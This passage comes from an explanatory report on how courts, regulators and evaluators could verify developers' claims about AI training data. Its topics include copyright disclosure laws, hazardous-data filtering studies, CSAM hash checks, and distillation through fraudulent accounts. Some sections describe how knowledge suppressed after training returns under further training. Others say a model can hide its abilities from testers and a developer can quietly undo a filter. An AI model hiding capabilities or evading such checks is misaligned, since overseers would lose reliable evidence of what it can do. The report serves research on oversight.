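- The *Central Hudson* test, for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest that the law directly advances. The law must not be more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, also for commercial speech, allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

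Judge Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. He was inclined to regard them as factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has used it only in cases about misleading advertising. He found it too early to tell under *Central Hudson* whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning this argument later, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

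Summaries as general as OpenAI's weaken both xAI's claim that complying would destroy its secrets and California's claim that the law helps consumers choose. If California demanded enough detail to help consumers choose, xAI's objections would become stronger.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Popular AI describes its argument that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a particular secret it would have to reveal. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state called the summaries "classic commercial speech".

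The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so the constitutional questions could return to the lower court regardless of who wins.

A broad ruling for xAI could still affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish safety information. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten those laws less than one based on free speech.

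A future law could avoid much of the trade secret problem by requiring developers to publish a cryptographic commitment to their data. Consumers would learn nothing from the commitment, but a court or regulator that later examined the dataset could detect whether the developer had changed it.

### The European summary and the regulator behind it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form (Article 53), and it lets a regulator demand more information in confidence. The summary requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the requirement on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary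 of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated four days earlier.

The form is more structured than California's list. It divides the data into public datasets, private datasets from other parties, pages collected by crawlers, user data, synthetic data and other data. Developers also use it to describe how they respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content. But they can give sizes in very wide ranges. The middle range for text, for example, runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

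OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. In the field for the most relevant domain names crawled, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". News is not a listed category, although "general-interest sites" might include it. When asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

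A publisher can check a little more with this document than with the Californian one. It can look up its articles in Common Crawl's public index and search its server logs for GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI names. A match in either place would not prove that OpenAI trained on the articles, because OpenAI filters what it collects. If the publisher found nothing, the articles could still have reached OpenAI through a partner or another website. OpenAI could also have used them to make its synthetic data, which it says it generated with three named models and others it does not name.

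Readers can also compare a developer's documents with each other. OpenAI's Californian summary says the company began collecting data in about 2018, but its European summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013. There may be a simple explanation, such as the earlier date including pages that somebody else collected, but the documents do not give one and an outsider cannot check.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, can require a developer to supply documents and information. The Act obliges officials to protect any trade secrets they receive. This avoids part of the conflict in California, because the developer can give the regulator details it would not publish.

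The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety and security. Others concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the underlying rules is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings from these requests or fined anyone over a training summary.

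The AI Office could compare a public summary with the developer's internal list of datasets, which readers of the summary cannot do. This would not prove that the summary is complete, since a developer could leave a dataset off both. The office's new whistleblower channel may help, because an employee may know about a dataset that appears in no document.

The publisher should not expect the AI Office to search for its articles, however. The Act's preamble says the office should check whether developers have met their duties, but should not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance. If the office came across the articles in a confidential document, its duty of secrecy would limit what it could tell the publisher.

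### Presuming that the developer used the work

Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The case is the first on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the court, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He was willing to presume, however, that the chatbot had used them to answer users' questions. The court does not have to follow his opinion.

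Under a rebuttable presumption, a court treats a fact as established until the other side disproves it. Three proposals would apply such a presumption to training data, each with a different trigger.

A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would have courts presume that a developer used a work if something about the model's development, use or output makes that plausible. The evidence might be a chatbot's close paraphrase of the work, or server logs showing the developer's crawler on the publisher's site.

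Under the European Parliament's position, a developer that failed to disclose its training data properly would be presumed to have used a work unless it proved otherwise. The Parliament voted on 10 March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The vote does not change the law, because new EU legislation normally has to start with a proposal from the Commission. The Commission has since consulted on copyright and AI, with a deadline of 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment* has a section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI, but the Commission does not appear to have proposed such a presumption.

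In the United States, the TRAIN Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence, without suing first. A court clerk would issue it to an owner who declared a good-faith belief that a developer had used its work. The developer would then have to provide records identifying the owner's works in its training data. If it did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the works. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

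The TRAIN Act's presumption targets developers that refuse to answer. A dishonest developer could answer with records that omit the 10,000 articles, and the presumption would not apply unless somebody discovered the omission. The French bill is harder to evade this way, because once the publisher produced its clue, the developer would have to persuade the court that it had not used the articles.

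The French approach depends more on the quality of the clue. Suppose a court accepted a positive result from a membership test with a false positive rate of 1%. A developer that had used none of the 10,000 articles would then have to disprove using about 100 of them, or almost all of them if it had trained on near copies. A planted random string would be a much safer basis for shifting the burden of proof. A crawler's visit is a weak clue about any one article, because developers crawl many sites and discard much of what they collect.

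### Could an honest developer rebut it?

A presumption is fair only if a developer that did not use the articles can show it. The model's behaviour will rarely be enough, because models fail to reproduce most of the texts they were trained on. The developer would need evidence about its data, which is hard to produce for a model it has already trained. It could commit to its dataset now and prove that the articles are absent, but that would not show that it had trained on this dataset alone. Re-running all the training would cost about as much as the original run, and a partial re-run could easily miss 10,000 articles among a billion documents. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would cost far more.

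In an ordinary American civil case, though, the developer would only have to show that it more likely than not left the articles out, not prove it with mathematical certainty. It could give a neutral expert all its stored data, training code and download records, have a responsible employee swear that nothing was missing, and let the publisher question that employee. The Midjourney order already requires much of this. A careful developer might well persuade a judge this way, but a dishonest one with consistent false records might too.

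The presumption would matter most when the data no longer exists. A developer that had lost its records would bear the consequences, even if it had not meant to withhold them from the other side. That gives developers a strong incentive to keep their records, but it could be harsh on a developer that had deleted personal data to comply with privacy law.

Companies that build on other people's models would have the least chance of rebutting the presumption. A small company that further trains an open model usually has no record of what data the original developer used. If the presumption applied to it, the company could be held responsible for articles it had never possessed and could not search for. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the presumption to each developer only for the training it carried out.

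The law would also need a rule for near copies. A developer might prove that it had excluded the publisher's website but still have trained on a syndicated version of the same story. The rule would have to specify whether the developer must prove only that it did not train on the website, or that it did not train on the story from any source.

### Who should pay for the uncertainty?

Rights holders' best argument is that the developer has the evidence. It knows which sites it crawled and which files it bought, and it can search them at moderate cost. Without that information, a publisher can spend years in discovery, and an author who can't afford to sue may never get that far. A presumption of use or an early subpoena would help smaller claimants such as these authors most. The presumption would help less in the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, which is now mainly about fair use.

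Developers object that they often cannot tell whose works are in their training data. A Californian bill would require them to identify the copyrighted ones. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues against the bill on the grounds that this information often does not exist and cannot realistically be obtained. A web page rarely states reliably who owns every photograph and paragraph on it, and a developer with a billion documents would have to find out for all of them.

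This objection is much stronger against a duty to list every copyrighted work than against a duty to answer questions about particular works. A publisher that sends the developer its 10,000 articles has already identified what it claims to own, so the developer only has to search for matches. This is quick for exact copies but harder for edited ones.

OpenAI opposes even the narrower duty to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that Mark Gray, the company's copyright policy counsel, told Californian lawmakers not to impose this duty on developers. Gray suggested that they concentrate on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes, and pointed to OpenAI's agreements with news organisations, though these do little for publishers without one.

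The sums at stake explain some of the resistance. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have let a copyright owner who did not receive the required information sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If a court counted each article separately, a publisher with 10,000 articles could claim at least $10 million without proving any loss. A developer might settle weak claims because answering them would cost more, and owners might send requests in bulk to get such settlements. Charging a fee for each search, or requiring some evidence first, would discourage this but also deter poorer authors.

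A presumption could also change how developers train their next models. Protecting a $500 million training run with attested hardware would cost an estimated $65 million, far less than Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*. A developer that had licensed its data or excluded disputed works could find this worthwhile, because it could answer each new claim by searching the same attested dataset. A developer that had used many disputed works would have less reason to pay, since the dataset would help every claimant prove that their works were included.

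## Checking safety claims about training data

Nobody has a complete list of hazardous documents, so a regulator checking whether a developer removed texts on building weapons can't just give the developer a list of articles to search for. Somebody has to judge each document by its content. The developer usually makes an exclusion or property claim, so the regulator has to check the whole dataset. For some material, such as images of child abuse, the law also restricts who may keep copies for comparison.

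A small omission can matter more for a safety claim than for a copyright claim, where a publisher that misses 100 of its 10,000 articles still has most of its case. *DETER* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers filtered medical text, as a harmless substitute for hazardous text, out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about as much text as 140 news articles, the model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This suggests that a developer could describe its filtered pre-training data truthfully and then undo much of the filter's effect in a very short later stage, although predicting medical text is not the same as being able to use it.

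### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to remove documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on such subjects. Any document containing at least two of the terms counted as suspect. The strictest version of the filter deleted every suspect document, or 8.42% of about 410 million documents. A milder version ran the suspect documents through a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, and kept those it classified as harmless.

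In the researchers' tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If one in 1,000 of the 410 million documents were hazardous, a 2% miss rate would leave about 8,200 hazardous documents in the collection. The miss rate on web pages could be higher, because most of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them.

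A developer can truthfully say that it filtered its data even if it trained on thousands of hazardous documents that the filter missed. A verifier could confirm that a particular filter processed every document, for instance if the developer ran it in an enclave. But the verifier would need a better filter than the developer's to confirm that nothing hazardous remained.

Accuracy figures for a filter can also mislead. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each with F1, which combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flags that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The best one scored 0.96. But when they used it on real training data to double-check flags from a classifier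 that needed less compute, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. The low-compute classifier worked better alone. The researchers suspect that their test documents, written by language models, differed too much from real ones.

Filtering whole documents can also leave knowledge behind in fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases quoted in them. A developer could truthfully have claimed to have kept only English documents, even though some French remained. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual medical tokens. Their largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they deleted whole documents instead, it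 did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested the same idea on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They removed viral proteins from the training data and, with the strictest filter, similar proteins from other organisms. The table compares the four filters.

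| Study | What the researchers removed | Effect on the filtered subject | Effect on other subjects | Computing cost of undoing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents on hazardous biology | Test score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing | Average score fell from 56.1% to 55.5% | Under $100 |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents on weapons | Test score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant drop | Not tested |
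| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens | Like training with a 7,000th of the computing | Slight drop in biology | Not given in dollars |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses | Almost none | $47 to $79 |

Maiwald and colleagues estimated both costs in the last column. The estimates cover only computing and assume that somebody already has suitable text or sequences. O'Brien and colleagues consider obtaining this data the harder part, since the biology papers and test questions they used belong to a project that cost more than $200,000 to produce. That difficulty may protect a published model against outsiders, but it does not stop a dishonest developer, whose own filter has already collected the hazardous documents in one place.

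Developers of commercial models publish too little about their filters for anyone to make this kind of comparison. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had measured success. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic describes its cleaning and filtering methods as "including deduplication and classification". A confidential check could reveal more without making anything dangerous public. For example, a regulator could mix 1,000 known hazardous documents into the raw data before the developer filtered it inside an enclave, and learn only how many remained afterwards.

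### Can a knowledge test replace inspection?

Asking the finished model questions about hazardous subjects is much easier than inspecting its data. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons. But a model can do well on the biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. They made one version of the test without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the choices together and instead compared the probability it gave to each answer. The 36.3% and 24.4% in the table come from this second version.

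Even a well-designed test needs a comparison. The 24.4% is informative because O'Brien and colleagues also trained an unfiltered model of the same size on the same kind of data. A verifier who gets 30% from a commercial model can't compare it with the score of an unfiltered version, because the developer probably never trained one. Membership inference has the same problem when it lacks a reference model.

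A developer can also get a low score by training the model on the hazardous documents and later training it to suppress what it learned. O'Brien and colleagues did this to an unfiltered model, using a method called circuit breaking, and it scored about the same as the filtered models on ordinary tests. When they trained both kinds of model further on harmless Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge quickly returned, while the filtered models still lacked it.

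A verifier with access to the model's weights could test a claim that hazardous material was filtered out of the training data by training the model further on unrelated text. If hazardous knowledge then appears, the model must have had it already. If it does not appear, it is more likely that the data was filtered, although a better method of suppressing the knowledge might survive the test. The verifier would not need to see the training data but would need the developer's permission to modify a copy of the model.

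A model can infer facts that no document in its training data states, so a high score does not prove that the developer failed to filter the data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from it. No statement named the city, but the model could then often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food. If the city's identity were hazardous information, a filter that deleted every document stating it would have removed none of these statements.

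The researchers also found that such inference was unreliable, and that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are old, and current ones may be less limited. Biological models show a related effect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The researchers trained it further on some of those viruses but held back one species. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as the harmless sequences it had originally learned from. A developer could therefore prove that it had excluded a particular virus and still have a model that predicts that virus well.

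Whether a knowledge test is good enough depends on the claim. A regulator that cares only about what people can do with the model may learn more from testing it, especially after further training, than from reading its training data. The regulator should also test the model with hazardous documents in the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use such documents to answer questions. But if the developer has stated in a contract or safety report that it removed certain data, the test can only make that statement more or less believable.

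### Images that nobody may keep

Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a developer can't keep copies to compare with its training data, and a court's expert can't ask for them. A few organisations, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, are allowed to examine reported images. They hash the images they confirm as illegal and share the hashes with companies. The developer then hashes every image in its training data and looks for matches, so its staff don't have to view any images.

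Companies also look for altered copies using perceptual hashes, which are fuzzy fingerprints for images. A simple version shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Resizing the image or slightly changing its colours alters only a few of the resulting 64 ones and zeros. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many companies use, detects altered copies more reliably.

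The best-known search of this kind concerned LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Developers had used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory selected links that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe, and used PhotoDNA to check the images without viewing them. Thiel also looked for images with embedding vectors close to those of known matches. Outside organisations with the legal authority to verify the results did so for some of them. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported 3,226 suspected CSAM entries, about one in every 1.8 million. LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 published a version with 2,236 links removed.

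The true number was probably higher. Some images had disappeared from the web before Thiel could check them, although a developer that had downloaded the collection earlier might still have them. A hash list also contains only images that somebody has already found, reported and confirmed, so it misses new photographs and new AI-generated images. Classifiers can flag new images, but they make mistakes, and developers can't lawfully collect examples to train them on. Even a clean dataset would not guarantee a safe model, because an image generator might combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children and of adults.

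In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had notified the American centre of hundreds of thousands of suspected items found in 2025 in data gathered for AI training. Amazon said it had removed the items before training. Other developers' accounts are more general. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says the developer filtered out "not safe for work" content and removed sensitive personal information. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work and gives no figures.

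A regulator could ask for the more precise statement that a search of the whole dataset against a named hash list on a certain date found no matches. The organisations that maintain these lists restrict access to them, partly because an offender could use one to learn which images the authorities know about. Private set intersection could reveal only the number of matches, keeping both the list and the dataset private. But as with the publisher's articles, a dishonest developer could leave the offending files out of the search.

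### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method generally legitimate, and developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Disputes arise when a company distills a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic also presents this as a safety problem, because the copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

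In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July, US officials accused Moonshot over a newer model, Kimi K3, but researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

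Account records can be strong evidence that somebody systematically collected a model's answers. To show that a rival trained on those answers, the accuser must also prove who controlled the accounts and that the answers went into training, because the rival might have collected them only to compare the two models. The rival's model sometimes calling itself Claude is weak evidence, because it could have learned the name from the many chatbot conversations people have posted online.

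A statistical test could help determine whether the rival trained on the answers the accuser sent to the suspicious accounts. Unlike the publisher, the accuser can produce its own comparison text by having the same version of its model answer the same questions again, with the same settings. If the rival did not train on the original answers, the original and new answers are exchangeable, as dataset inference requires.

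The signal may also be fairly strong, because developers often distil by training a model to imitate example answers, and the *WildTrace* tests worked best on that stage of post-training. If the scores follow a bell curve, then at the lowest AUC for that stage, 0.60, the accuser would need about 490 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the training, with a false positive rate of one in a million. If the rival had used only a tenth of the answers, the accuser would need about 49,000 of each kind, which is still a small part of 16 million.

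The accuser can run the test itself if the rival has released the weights, as many Chinese developers do. Otherwise the rival would have to cooperate. The accuser must also still have the old version of its own model, because a newer version might write differently. Rewriting the answers before training would weaken the evidence, as it does for articles. A positive result would not show whether the rival ran the accounts itself or bought the answers from somebody who did.

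The rival also needs protection, because the accuser holds the records and could insert text that it knows the rival used lawfully. A neutral expert could draw the answers at random from records the accuser had committed to before the rival released its model. For future disputes, the accuser could also plant random marks in its answers. None of the accusers appears to have published either kind of test.

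### What outside evaluators can see

Some developers already let outside organisations examine their safety claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such evidence helps a reviewer judge the company's reasoning, but it would not show whether a data filter had worked.

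Evaluators gained more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

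Access like an employee's may not include the training data, which a company may also restrict internally, and at OpenAI it would depend on the agreed scope. No evaluator appears to have published results from searching either company's training data, though both arrangements could in principle allow such a search. An evaluator inside the company could search with the developer's own tools, so no data would have to leave the company. It could also look for missing datasets by comparing the developer's list with the training code and storage records, and by questioning the engineers. The evaluator would have to keep the data secret, and developers might trust an organisation they had chosen to do this more readily than they would trust a publisher's expert.

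### Checks between countries

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the same problem with even less trust. Choi and colleagues point out that countries building militarily important AI systems may not believe each other's claims about what those systems can do, which makes it hard to agree on limits. A developer can hide a model's abilities from testers, so testing alone is not enough. If inspectors know what data went into the model, they have a better idea of which abilities to look for.

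Data also helps inspectors check a limit on computing. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, this gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that training actually used 3.1 × 10²², mostly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. A country that declared only half of its training tokens would halve the estimate and might appear to be within the limit.

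Inspectors would have a good chance of detecting an omission that large by re-running parts of the training. A ban on a particular kind of data, such as text on carrying out cyberattacks, would be much harder to enforce. Partial re-runs can easily miss small additions, and in the filtering experiments a small amount of text restored much of what a model had lost.

A government is also unlikely to show a rival the data behind a military model so that the rival can re-run the training. It might not trust an enclave on chips designed in the rival's country, and zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computing. All these methods check only the training runs that a country declares. To find a secret run, inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales or the electricity use of data centres.
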